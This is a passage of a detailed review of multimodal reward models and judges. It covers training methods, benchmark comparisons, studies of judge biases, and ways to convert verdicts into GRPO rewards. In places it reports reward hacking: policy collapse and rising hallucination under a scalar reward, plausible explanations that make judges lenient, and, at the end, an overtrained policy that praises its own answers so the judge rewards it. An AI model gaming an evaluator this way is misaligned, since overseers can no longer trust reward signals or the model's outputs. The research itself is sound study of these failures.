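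MSRL adds both in three stages. The judge starts with text only. It learns the layout from 40,000 worked examples and then trains with GRPO on 400,000 text preference pairs, while the parts that process images stay frozen.

The next stage extends this skill to images. GPT-5 writes captions for the images and videos in about 19,000 multimodal pairs. The judge first trains on these captions and receives a bonus of 0.2 when it names the type of task correctly. It then writes several rationales for each pair. The researchers discard the rationales that disagree with the majority verdict, keep the one in which the judge is most confident, and train the judge to produce both the caption and that rationale from the image. For the kayaker, the judge would first reason from a written description of a yellow jacket and later learn to write that description from the photograph.

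Finally, the judge trains with GRPO on about 20,000 pairs that include the actual images and videos.

The finished 8B judge scores 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, 11.6 points above the scalar baseline. Replacing scores with one-word verdicts adds 2.3 of those points. Without the text stage, the method reaches 68.8%, so captions, imitation and reinforcement learning on multimodal pairs add another 2.2. The text stage adds the remaining 7.1. Skipping the final stage lowers accuracy less, to 72.6%.

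That 7.1-point difference still has several possible causes, because removing the text stage removes the worked examples, the 400,000 extra labels and most of the reinforcement learning. Wang, Huo and colleagues say that imitation learning on large text datasets generalized less well than reinforcement learning, but give no figures. They also didn't train a scalar model on the 400,000 text pairs, which would have been the fairest test.

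Other papers suggest that a scalar model would have gained as well. *Omni-Reward* trained one on text pairs alone, and its accuracy rose from the base model's 51.9% to 54.7% on questions about images and from 60.5% to 69.8% on questions about audio. In *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a scalar model trained on 378,000 text pairs scored 71.4% on Multimodal RewardBench, higher than when it was trained on any of the five multimodal datasets tested. But it scored only 59.8% overall on VL-RewardBench, so training on text doesn't replace training on images for every test.

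The size of MSRL's gain also depends on the smallest group of pairs, the 183 general requests. At 8B, accuracy on this group rose from 57.2% to 75.4%, while it rose by 3.7 points on false claims and 6.0 on reasoning. The overall gain over the judge baseline is 9.3 points if the three groups are weighted equally, but about 6.4 if every pair is. At 4B, the largest gain was on false claims.

In an experiment reported in the supplement, the researchers replaced the images in VL-RewardBench with GPT-5's captions. Judges trained on captions scored up to 75.5%, about the same as the finished judge did with the images. An accurate description from a stronger model was apparently as useful to the judge as the image.

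### BaseReward: a better scalar baseline

Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared several designs using one base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the roughly 200,000 pairs used for R1-Reward. The "overall" column in their table averages the two benchmarks, so the figures below show each benchmark separately. The last column shows the second benchmark's score recalculated without its safety category.

| Design | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Same, without safety |
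|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 75.6 | 64.5 | 68.1 |
| Judge, verdict only | 73.1 | 69.3 | 68.3 |
| Reasoning judge, worked examples only | 64.1 | 72.5 | 68.6 |
| R1-Reward, after reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 82.2 | 79.3 |

On Multimodal RewardBench, the first three designs differ by 8 points, but they are nearly tied when the safety pairs are excluded. The scalar model got 42.9% of the safety pairs right, compared with 95.7% for the reasoning judge. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the judges' advantage in safety and coding to what the base model already knows, and expect a scalar model to match them if it has suitable training data. Their tests support this for safety, since a scalar model trained only on Tulu-3's text pairs got 94.7% of the safety pairs right. No dataset they tried helped much with coding.

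The last row is the best evidence for reasoning judges. R1-Reward's reinforcement learning used only the harder pairs from the same set, yet accuracy outside safety rose by almost 11 points. However, the figures match R1-Reward's published scores, so the team may have copied them instead of repeating the training. R1-Reward also still scores 4 points below the scalar model on VL-RewardBench.

The scalar result casts doubt on R1-Reward's original comparison, in which a scalar model trained from the same base and on the same data scored 56.4% on VL-RewardBench. In *BaseReward*, which has the same lead author, a standard one-layer scoring head scored 71.2% overall and a two-layer head scored 76.5%, compared with 71.9% for R1-Reward. *BaseReward* doesn't explain the increase from 56.4%, but R1-Reward's original lead was probably due mostly to a weak baseline.

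*Omni-Reward* also trained both designs, but under conditions too different to show which is more accurate. Its scalar model trained on all 317,000 pairs, while its judge trained on 10,000 and started from another base model. The scalar model scored 65.4% and the judge 60.2% on the paper's own benchmark, which allows ties. The scoring also favored the scalar model, because the researchers counted two answers as tied when its scores for them were close and chose the cutoff that gave the highest accuracy, whereas the judge had to declare ties itself.

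### Scoring all answers at once

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, built a scalar model that can compare answers as a judge does, because it reads the prompt and every answer as one long text. A small network then turns the model's internal representation at the end of each answer into a score. Training minimizes

loss = −log [exp(r_best) / Σ exp(r_i)]

where r_i is the score of answer i and the sum covers all the answers. Suppose four descriptions of the kayaker get scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, and people preferred the first. The formula gives that answer a probability of 0.61 and a loss of 0.49. With only two answers, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss. The model reads from left to right, so the last answer's score can reflect all the others, but the first answer's can't. The researchers shuffled the answers during training to keep the model from favoring a position.

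Scoring the answers together rather than separately helped one base model far more than another. Yang and colleagues trained joint and separate scoring versions of each model on the same 73,000 examples and averaged their accuracy over six benchmarks. With Molmo2-4B, joint scoring averaged 64.8% and separate scoring 54.0%. With Qwen3-VL-4B, joint scoring averaged 65.1% and separate scoring 63.0%, though separate scoring was better on three of the six benchmarks, including VL-RewardBench.

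The paper's main result is an average of 71.2% for the Molmo2 version, against 66.5% for R1-Reward and 69.5% for GPT-5. The Qwen3-VL version gets 65.1%. The gap between the Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL versions probably reflects training data more than the choice of base model. Molmo2 reached 71.2% with 436,000 training examples but 64.8% in the experiment with 73,000, and the Qwen3-VL version's scores are almost identical to those from the smaller experiment.

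With the extra data, Molmo2's score on VL-RewardBench rose from 62.1% to 82.2%, but its score on Multimodal RewardBench fell from 73.8% to 73.2%. The training data include VLFeedback, WildVision, POVID and RLAIF-V, four of the five preference datasets that supplied pairs for VL-RewardBench. Yang and colleagues report no check for overlap. The model may have learned skills that carry over to similar pairs, or it may have seen some of the test pairs in training.

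BaseReward's final training set also contains RLAIF-V. A scalar model trained on that dataset alone was correct on 92.4% of the pairs about false claims but only 55.4% of the reasoning pairs. The problem also affects judges, since R1-Reward's training data draw on VLFeedback and on RLHF-V, the fifth source.

### What the scores cost

Joint scoring reads the image or video once instead of once per answer, so it saves the most time and computation when the image or video makes up most of the input. For four answers about a video, it was up to 3.9 times faster than separate scoring and used about a quarter of the computation. For images, it was about twice as fast. The time it took stayed nearly constant as the number of answers grew from 2 to 16.

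These figures compare two scalar designs, and generative judges require far more computation. To rank a GRPO group of eight outputs with R1-Reward, Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared every pair in both orders. That takes 56 comparisons, each with written reasoning, while an ordinary scalar model quickly scores each of the eight outputs once. A group of 16 would take 240 comparisons. They report that waiting for R1-Reward's verdicts took up much of the training time.

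A judge trained on pairs of answers may do badly when picking the best of several at once, although this could save time. On a test with four answers per image, R1-Reward found the best one 58.8% of the time when it compared all six pairs, but only 40.0% of the time when it saw all four at once. GPT-5 scored about 87% both ways.

### Accuracy and usefulness in training

The table combines results from *BaseReward*, *MSRL* and *You Only Judge Once*. In these papers, scalar models score highest on VL-RewardBench, while judges score highest on Multimodal RewardBench.

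| Model | Design | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Only Judge Once, Molmo2-4B | Scalar | 82.2 | 73.2 |
| BaseReward, 7B | Scalar | 80.9 | 72.8 |
| MSRL, 8B | Reasoning judge | 75.9 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5 | Prompted judge | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Prompted judge | 73.4 | 91.1 |
| R1-Reward, 7B | Reasoning judge | 71.4 | 82.2 |

The scores in the second column were averaged in different ways, and the four-group average benefits MSRL and Gemini 3 Pro. But averaging alone can't explain differences of 10 points or more. Safety and coding probably account for some of the judges' lead in that column, and overlapping data may account for some of the scalar models' lead on VL-RewardBench.

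Accuracy tests therefore provide little evidence that reward models improve simply by producing verdicts as text. They provide better evidence for using reinforcement learning to improve a judge that already reasons, and for adding text pairs, which seems to help both designs. The tests don't measure explanations or the ability to follow new criteria, two features that attracted some developers to judges.

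Accuracy tests also don't directly show how useful a reward model is in training. Li and colleagues tested a simpler use, in which a judge picks the best of eight answers to each exam question. With GPT-4o as the judge, one model's score rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Across six judges, higher accuracy on VL-RewardBench went with larger improvements, with correlations above 0.9. But the model writing the answers wasn't trained during the test, so it couldn't learn which answers the judge tends to pick.

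Zhang, Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter policy with each reward model. The policy's win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended conversation about images, rose from 48.4% to 51.4% with R1-Reward and to 54.0% with BaseReward. R1-Reward was slightly ahead on two other benchmarks, although the paper says BaseReward was better on all of them. BaseReward had also been trained on 2.8 million pairs, 14 times as many as R1-Reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their designs. On mathematics, training with either reward model made the policy slightly worse, while a simple check against stored answers raised its score from 61.8% to 63.1%. The score reached 64.3% when the check was applied first and BaseReward scored only the answers that failed it.

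Yang and colleagues trained Molmo2-4B with each of their two scalar designs. Joint scoring raised the model's WildVision win rate from 54.6% to 60.2%, while separate scoring raised it to 55.8%. Joint scoring also preserved the model's results on 24 standard benchmarks. The size of the gap between the two designs is uncertain because the runs used different learning rates and different penalties for drifting from the original model, and a GPT-4 judge graded the conversations.

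The figure for separate scoring comes from the best of four runs. In another run, the policy collapsed into meaningless repetition, and in a third, its hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. Yang and colleagues classify both as reward hacking. All four runs used the same reward model design but trained the policy differently, so a benchmark score for the reward model alone could not have distinguished the run that improved slightly from the one that collapsed.

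## Tests of bias in judges that see images

A judge can agree with most of a benchmark's labels for the wrong reason. If people usually prefer the more detailed answer, a judge that always picks the more detailed answer will score well without using the image. To find such shortcuts, researchers change one feature of the judge's input, keep the rest fixed and check whether the verdict changes. With the kayaker pair, they could remove the photograph, which should make the judge less accurate, or swap the order of the answers, which should not affect which answer it picks.

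A bias test can show that a judge has a bias, but like an accuracy test, it can't show that a policy will learn to exploit it. The four main studies below tested only generative judges, most of them general-purpose models with a judging prompt, so they can't show whether scalar models have the same biases.

### Removing the image

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, gave six judges the same pairs of answers with and without the image. They define

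image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

GPT-4o scored 66.5% with the image and 65.5% without it on MLLM-as-a-Judge, a 2024 benchmark of 7,756 answer pairs with human preferences. On VL-RewardBench, it scored 61.1% with the image and 57.9% without it. No judge gained much more than 4 points from the image on either benchmark, and two scored slightly higher without it on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

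A low image reliance score doesn't prove that a judge ignores the image, because the text alone may be enough to tell which answer people preferred. Zou and colleagues looked for a cue in the text and settled on informativeness, meaning how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. GPT-4o read each pair without the image and picked the more informative answer. Its picks matched human picks for 91 of 100 sampled pairs on one benchmark and 94 of 100 on the other.

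The researchers then split the pairs into those where people preferred the more informative answer and those where they preferred the less informative one. In the second group, the extra detail is misleading. They define

informativeness bias = accuracy when the preferred answer is more informative − accuracy when it is less informative

The table gives the results on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

| Judge | Preferred answer is more informative | Preferred answer is less informative | Informativeness bias |
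|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 |

The first four judges' accuracy falls by 40.6 to 59.0 points when the more informative answer is the wrong one, and all five judges do worse than chance on those pairs.

The overall accuracy figures do not show this because the more informative answer is the worse one in only 32% of the benchmark's pairs. A judge that always picked the more informative answer would get 68% right, slightly more than GPT-4o does. When the researchers balanced the two kinds of pair, accuracy dropped to around 55%.

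Zou and colleagues argue that an unbiased judge should have an informativeness bias near zero, but that standard is probably too strict. Common judging instructions ask for depth and detail as well as accuracy, so a judge that can't make out the image has some reason to favor the fuller answer. Part of the measured bias may therefore come from poor perception rather than a misplaced preference.

One of their examples suggests that perception isn't the whole problem. The question is what a park is called. Answer A is that the image doesn't show the name, and answer B is a name supposedly inscribed on the bench. Human annotators chose A, but the judge chose B. When the researchers put the question to the same model directly, it correctly replied that the image doesn't show the name. They present several similar cases but don't count how often this happens.

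Informative answers tend to be longer, so the bias could be a preference for length. To check, the researchers had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair by repeating its content, and kept the pairs whose lengths then differed by no more than five words. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 40.6 to 33.7. Length therefore explains some of the effect, but not most of it. The control isn't perfect, since a judge might mark the padded answer down for being repetitive.

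### Correcting the answers before comparing them

One possible remedy is to have the judge answer the question itself and use that answer as a reference. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy on the misleading pairs from 26.3% to 31.8%, but overall accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy on the other pairs fell from 85.3% to 80.7% because the judge began rejecting true details that were missing from its own answer.

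As a remedy, Zou and colleagues propose BIRCH, which builds the reference from the candidate answers instead. The judge corrects each answer against the image, merges the corrected versions into one text called the anchor, and compares the original answers with it. In their illustration, a candidate answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747, but the image doesn't confirm the model. In the anchor, the judge describes it as a commercial airliner whose exact model is uncertain. The anchor keeps true details from both answers, so the judge has less reason to penalize those details.

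BIRCH raised accuracy for all eight judges tested, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.1% to 67.0% on VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o improved on both kinds of pair, but it still judged only 45.3% of the misleading pairs correctly, and its informativeness bias remained at 44.8 points.

BIRCH depends on the judge's ability to correct the answers. Weaker models gained least, and in one failure the judge left a figure of 5.2 million in the anchor when the correct value was 5,200 million. In another, the anchor was accurate but the judge still chose the fuller, worse answer. BIRCH also roughly doubles the time per judgment, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds for one 8-billion-parameter model.

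### Errors that judges see and don't penalize

In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) counted how often judges make the kind of error in the park-bench example. They took correct answers and changed only the claims about the image, such as a color, a number or a position, while keeping the reasoning fluent. In the kayaker example, a yellow jacket would become a red one. A judge makes a "perceptual judgment error" if it scores the altered answer at least as high as the correct one.

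The researchers also asked each judge the original question directly. If the judge answered wrongly, they attributed its error to misperceiving the image. If it answered correctly but still did not prefer the correct answer, they concluded that it had relied on the answer's description instead of the image itself.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Errors: judge misperceived the image | Errors: judge perceived it correctly |
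|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge after Park and colleagues' training | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

More than half of the errors by the two untreated judges fall in the last column, so better vision alone would not remove them. The split is approximate, though, because a judge can answer the question correctly without noticing the detail that the researchers altered.

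The judges caught bad reasoning more easily than false visual claims. The untreated judges identified the correct answer more than 80% of the time when the researchers corrupted both the reasoning and the visual claim, but their accuracy was over 10 points lower when only the visual claim was false.

To train a better judge, Park and colleagues built about 3,000 sets of three answers: one correct, one with a false visual claim, and one with both a false claim and bad reasoning. The judge ranks the three, and GRPO gives it a reward of 1 for the right order, 2/3 or 1/3 for partly right orders, and 0 for the exact reverse or an output in the wrong format. After training, Flex-Judge's error rate on the altered answers fell from 23.5% to 14.3%, and both kinds of error became less common. But the researchers built the test with the same kind of edit as the training data, so the judge may have partly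 learned to recognize those edits.

General agreement with people improved less, and training on the altered answers helped only slightly more than training on ordinary preference pairs. Excluding ties, Flex-Judge matched 62.3% of human preferences before training. Training on ordinary pairs raised this to 64.1%, and the same amount of training on the altered answers raised it to 64.4%. Switching from pairs to rankings of three raised it to 64.8%.

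Park and colleagues also describe their judges as comparable to GPT-4o at scoring single answers. They report an average correlation with human scores of 0.457 for their version of Qwen3-VL-4B, against 0.439 for GPT-4o. However, the correlations they list for the 14 tasks average 0.381 for their judge, while GPT-4o's average 0.439, as reported.

### Missing and mismatched inputs

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) extended the method to nine changes and 26 models. A judge scores an answer from 1 to 10, then scores it again after the researchers alter the question or the image. The benchmark has 1,804 samples from 29 sources, and human reviewers checked that the questions about images couldn't be answered from the text alone.

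Five of the changes remove or replace something the judge needs, so the score should fall. For these, the researchers measure

sensitivity = (original score − new score) / (original score − 1)

and count any rise in the score as 0. If an answer about the kayaker gets 9 with the photograph and 8 with a black rectangle in its place, the sensitivity is 1/8, or 0.125. A fall from 9 to 1 would give 1. The other four changes shouldn't affect the score, and for these they measure

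stability = 1 − |original score − new score| / largest possible change

A move from 9 to 8 then gives 0.875. The two measures are called Bias-Deviation and Bias-Conformity in the paper, and higher is better for both.

| Change | Score should | Average of all judges | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Fall | 0.287 | 0.912 | 0.680 | 0.192 |
| No question | Fall | 0.317 | 0.278 | 0.589 | 0.211 |
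| Black image and no question | Fall | 0.547 | 0.988 | 0.917 | 0.200 |
| Unrelated question | Fall | 0.976 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Unrelated image | Fall | 0.516 | 0.955 | 0.959 | 0.296 |
| Image description added to the question | Stay | 0.856 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Unrelated image added to a text task | Stay | 0.905 | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.961 |
| Image rotated, recolored or otherwise altered | Stay | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.867 |
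| Keywords or the question written on the image | Stay | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.903 | 0.908 |

Judges almost always detected when an answer didn't fit the question, but they often missed when it didn't fit the image. In one case, the question required a calculation from a 1970s financial report, and the researchers replaced the report with a picture of elephants. The judge identified the picture as unrelated, treated this as irrelevant to the task, and assessed only whether the answer was internally consistent.

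Some of these inputs arguably have no right score, since nobody can grade an answer to a missing question. Lee and colleagues reran the test on three judges with the option of declining to score. GPT-5 mini declined 87% of the time when both question and image were missing, so the main results for that case probably overstate the problem. When only the image was blacked out, it declined 9% of the time, and its sensitivity on the remaining samples was only 0.123.

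The stability results also need some caution. The altered images include mirrored and upside-down versions, and a judge should change its score for an answer about left and right if the picture has been flipped. A judge that gave every answer the same score, regardless of quality, would also get a perfect stability score of 1. This may help explain why LLaVA-Critic-72B, a model trained specifically for judging, has stability scores above 0.92 but a sensitivity of only 0.147 to a black image.

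Newer models weren't consistently better. Averaged over all nine changes, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.869, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.616, below the older o3 at 0.675. Reasoning before the verdict usually helped. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.815 to 0.858, but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's.

Telling the judge to inspect the question, image and answer separately raised GPT-5 mini's average from 0.612 to 0.645 and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 0.660 to 0.726. The instruction made both judges more sensitive to missing inputs but less stable under changes that shouldn't matter.

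### Position, length and self-preference

Three other biases, first studied in judges of text, also appear in judges that see images. Position bias, the target of Kumar and colleagues' swap reward, is the easiest to measure. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) uses pair accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 50% on ordinary accuracy and 0% on pair accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested five judges on 200 pairs and found that they varied widely in how consistently they chose the same answer when the order was swapped.

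In the same tests, Lee and colleagues found that judges were even more vulnerable to padding. When they added filler sentences that didn't change an answer's meaning, some judges strongly preferred the padded version. Zou and colleagues measured length bias as the difference in a judge's accuracy between pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. The difference was 32.9 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

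Training a judge with verifiable rewards doesn't necessarily remove length bias. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, built 1,610 pairs in which one answer is much longer than the other. They report length bias in GPT models and in specialized judges, a group that includes R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think, even though they had told the specialized judges to put accuracy first. Some of the pairs contain a bare correct answer and a long, wrong chain of reasoning, on questions that every model in their pool had failed to solve. A judge may choose the long answer in those pairs because it can't solve the problem either, rather than because it prefers length.

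Self-preference is harder to isolate, because a model may rate its own outputs highly when they are better. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and then score all the captions, including their own, producing about 1.3 million scores. They first rescaled each judge's scores to the same mean and spread, so that a generous judge wouldn't look biased. They then rescaled the 12 ratings that each model's captions received, so that good captions wouldn't make their author look biased. The resulting score for a judge's own captions is 0 if the judge rates them as the average judge does.

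All 12 models scored above 0. When the judges also had human captions for reference, scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o at 0.55 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.64. The maximum possible with 12 ratings is about 3.3. The scores measure how unusual a judge's rating of its own captions is, not how many points the judge adds. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption, which mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture.

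The preference extends to related models. Among four judges built on Qwen language models, 9 of the 12 ratings they gave one another were higher than the average judge's. A policy might therefore have an advantage with a judge from the same family, although Koyama and colleagues tested only captions. They also combined five judges into a weighted panel, which reduced GPT-4o's advantage from 1.08 to 0.23 when no reference captions were available. The panel agreed with people slightly better than GPT-4o did on one caption benchmark and slightly worse on another. Each panel score requires running five models.

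### Explanations and the newest judges

When a policy reasons before answering, the judge sees an explanation along with the answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested how the explanation alone affects the judge's verdict. They collected 180 answers, 96 of them wrong, to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke false claims. Fourteen judges marked each answer correct or incorrect, first without an explanation and then with different explanations supporting it.

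On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when given no explanation, 29.7% when given a plain justification, and 28.6% when given the reasoning that originally came with the answer. Deliberately persuasive arguments had no more effect than plain ones. But the judges also rejected fewer right answers when given a plain justification, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. Overall accuracy therefore fell by less than 2 points, so the change would be easy to miss on a benchmark.

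Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two possible causes. A judge might become worse at telling right from wrong, or it might simply become more lenient. With z as the function that converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, they compute

discriminability = z(rejection rate for wrong answers) − z(rejection rate for right answers)

criterion = half the sum of the same two z values

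A lower criterion means a more lenient judge. Calculated from the average rates, the criterion falls from −0.46 to −0.84 with plain justifications, while discriminability barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.61. The paper's own averages over individual judges show the same pattern. If every output in a GRPO group came with a plausible explanation, this leniency should largely cancel out, because GRPO uses only the differences in reward within the group. If only some outputs had one, they would gain an advantage whether they were right or wrong.

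The effect also appeared on easy questions. On a separate set that the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that a judge can answer a question correctly and still accept a wrong answer to it.

Judges with openly available weights were the most affected. Their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points when the answers came with an explanation. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The other two rejected more wrong answers when given an explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%. Luna still accepted most wrong answers, and explanations made it more lenient on a separate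 test about locating objects in images.

The two best remedies were telling the judge to decide conservatively, which increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25% on average compared with explanations alone, and having it answer the question before judging, which increased it by 13%. The results depended heavily on the model. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B but lowered it by 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B, so a developer would have to test the remedy on the judge that will supply the rewards.

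## Studies that use a judge's verdicts to train a policy

GRPO needs one number for every output, but a judge produces text. Developers can turn the text into a number in several ways. The choice affects what the policy learns, how much the judging costs and which of the judge's errors the policy can exploit.

### From a verdict to a number

Suppose a policy writes captions for the kayaker photograph and a judge rates each one from 1 to 10. The judge assigns a probability to every possible rating. If it puts 0.6 on "7" and 0.4 on "8", the likeliest rating is 7, but the expected score is

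0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4

A second caption, with 0.9 on "7" and 0.1 on "8", gets 7.1. If the reward were the most likely rating, both captions would get the same reward and GRPO couldn't favor either one, but the expected score ranks them. *UniWorld-V2* (2025), a paper on image editing, computes the expected score from ratings of 0 to 5 and rescales it to run from 0 to 1.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), a study of text judges, found that the expected score was consistently more accurate than the most likely score. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that the expected score was usually better, but that the best rating scale varied by judge and dataset.

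Written reasoning reduces the benefit of using the expected score. After writing reasoning that supports a 7, a judge tends to put nearly all its probability on "7", so the expected score is close to the most likely one. *UniWorld-V2* therefore uses a judge that scores images without reasoning. *MT-EditFlow* (2026), which also covers image editing, favors reasoning before scoring because the resulting scores agreed better with human judgments, although they also varied more.

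A pairwise judge doesn't give a caption a score of its own, so developers count wins:

win rate = comparisons won / (group size − 1)

If caption A beats the other three in its group, B beats two, C beats one and D beats none, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. These rewards don't measure absolute quality, since the best of four bad captions also gets 1.

With a rubric, the judge scores several criteria, and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores. Suppose the right jacket color is worth 0.5, staying under 20 words 0.3 and a suitable tone 0.2. A caption that meets the first two and earns half credit for tone gets 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. A caption that gets the color wrong can still earn 0.5. Criteria whose scores vary widely can also dominate the sum, so MT-EditFlow computes a separate advantage for each criterion and then combines the advantages.

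Finally, the judge can compare an output with a reference answer. If the reference is "a yellow jacket" and the policy writes "a bright yellow waterproof", an exact match fails, but a judge can recognize that the two agree and give a reward of 1. This works only for prompts that have a reference answer.

### What each method costs

Scoring a group of 8 outputs one at a time takes 8 calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 calls, or 56 in both orders, as with R1-Reward. Checking each output against a reference takes 8 calls. Using a rubric also takes 8 if the judge handles all the criteria together, but checking 10 criteria separately would take 80.

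The number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the group size, which has led to several designs that need fewer. *ArenaRL* (2026) compares five tournament layouts, using the full set of pairs as the standard for the others. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a text-only study, runs repeated knockout tournaments. In *Reasoning Arena* (2026), each new output faces only the best, the worst and the median of those already finished. Because some outputs face tougher opponents than others, the method fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results instead of using raw win rates.

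| Method | Calls for 8 outputs | Calls for 16 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One score per output | 8 | 16 |
| Every pair, in one order | 28 | 120 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 56 | 240 |
| Knockout tournament, run three times | 21 | 45 |
| Up to three opponents per output | At most 24 | At most 48 |

The waiting time depends on how many calls run in parallel. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Pref-GRPO* for an image generator with four groups per training step. With groups of 8, pointwise scoring took 3 seconds per step and pairwise judging took 7. With groups of 16, they took 5 and 22 seconds. The paper reports 112 calls per step for groups of 8, which implies that the judge saw each pair in only one order and that any position bias went uncorrected.

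It isn't clear how much accuracy is lost by using knockout tournaments, which need fewer comparisons than judging every pair. Yang and colleagues trained a policy to write research reports and scored it out of 100. After 600 steps, training with three knockout rounds gave a score of 52.3, while training with all pairs gave 46.3. After 1,100 steps, all pairs led by 50.6 to 47.8. With four knockout rounds, the score was 46.3 after 600 steps and 55.0 after 1,100. Swings this large suggest that much of the difference between designs is noise.

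### Generative RLHF-V

In *Generative RLHF-V* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhou, Ji and colleagues trained a judge with reinforcement learning and then trained policies on its comparisons.

The judge reads an image, a question and two answers. It writes its own criteria, analyzes the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. Its reward is +1 if the answer labeled as better gets the higher score and −1 otherwise, including for a tie. Training used 30,000 preference pairs about helpfulness and a second dataset about safety. A 3-billion-parameter judge then supplied rewards for policies with 2 and 3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter judge supplied them for two 7-billion-parameter policies.

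For each question, the policy writes five answers and the judge compares them in pairs. An answer's reward is the average of the scores it receives. If the yellow-jacket answer gets 8, 9, 7 and 8 against the other four, its reward is 8. Unlike a win rate, this average reflects how far apart the judge scores two answers. The paper's formula averages over both orders of each pair, but the code in its appendix submits each pair only once.

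Comparing answers in groups made the scores somewhat more accurate. In one test, the trained judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.37 to 0.43. An untrained judge's correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.41, so training did little for this skill.

Zhou and colleagues report that their method improved the four policies by an average of 18.1% across seven benchmarks, compared with 5.3% for the baseline, which used scalar reward models. They don't say how they averaged the results. The table below gives plain averages, in points, of the gains in their published scores. All four rows show results with GRPO.

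| Source of the reward | Average gain, seven benchmarks | Average gain without MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Untrained judge | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Judge trained to imitate labeled scores | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| Judge trained with reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 10.3 |

By this count, the gain is 14.7 points rather than 18.1, and a large part of it comes from MM-SafetyBench, which tests responses to unsafe requests. The method raised scores on that benchmark by 24 to 60 points. A policy can score higher on such requests just by refusing more often, so the last column is a better guide to general ability. The ranking is the same in both columns.

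The first row differs from the others in both model type and scoring method, because the scalar model scored each answer alone while the three judges compared answers in groups. The gaps between the judges are better evidence because they share a scoring method. They suggest that a judge trained with reinforcement learning is a more useful source of rewards than one trained by imitation, by about 5 points.

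Zhou and colleagues also gave the judge the criteria that annotators had used. Its accuracy on the training dataset rose from 79% to 83%, but it did worse on three other preference datasets. Policies trained with it scored lower on all five benchmarks reported, by 1.4 to 8.2 points. The researchers found that the judge applied fixed criteria rigidly, but wrote criteria suited to the question when it was given none. Fixed criteria give a developer more control over a judge, but in this experiment they made it less useful outside the data they came from.

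### Policies that praised themselves

Zhou and colleagues then deliberately overtrained the system by training both the judge and the policy for five passes through the data instead of two. The policy began to add long passages about the merits of its own answers, and the judge rewarded it for doing so.

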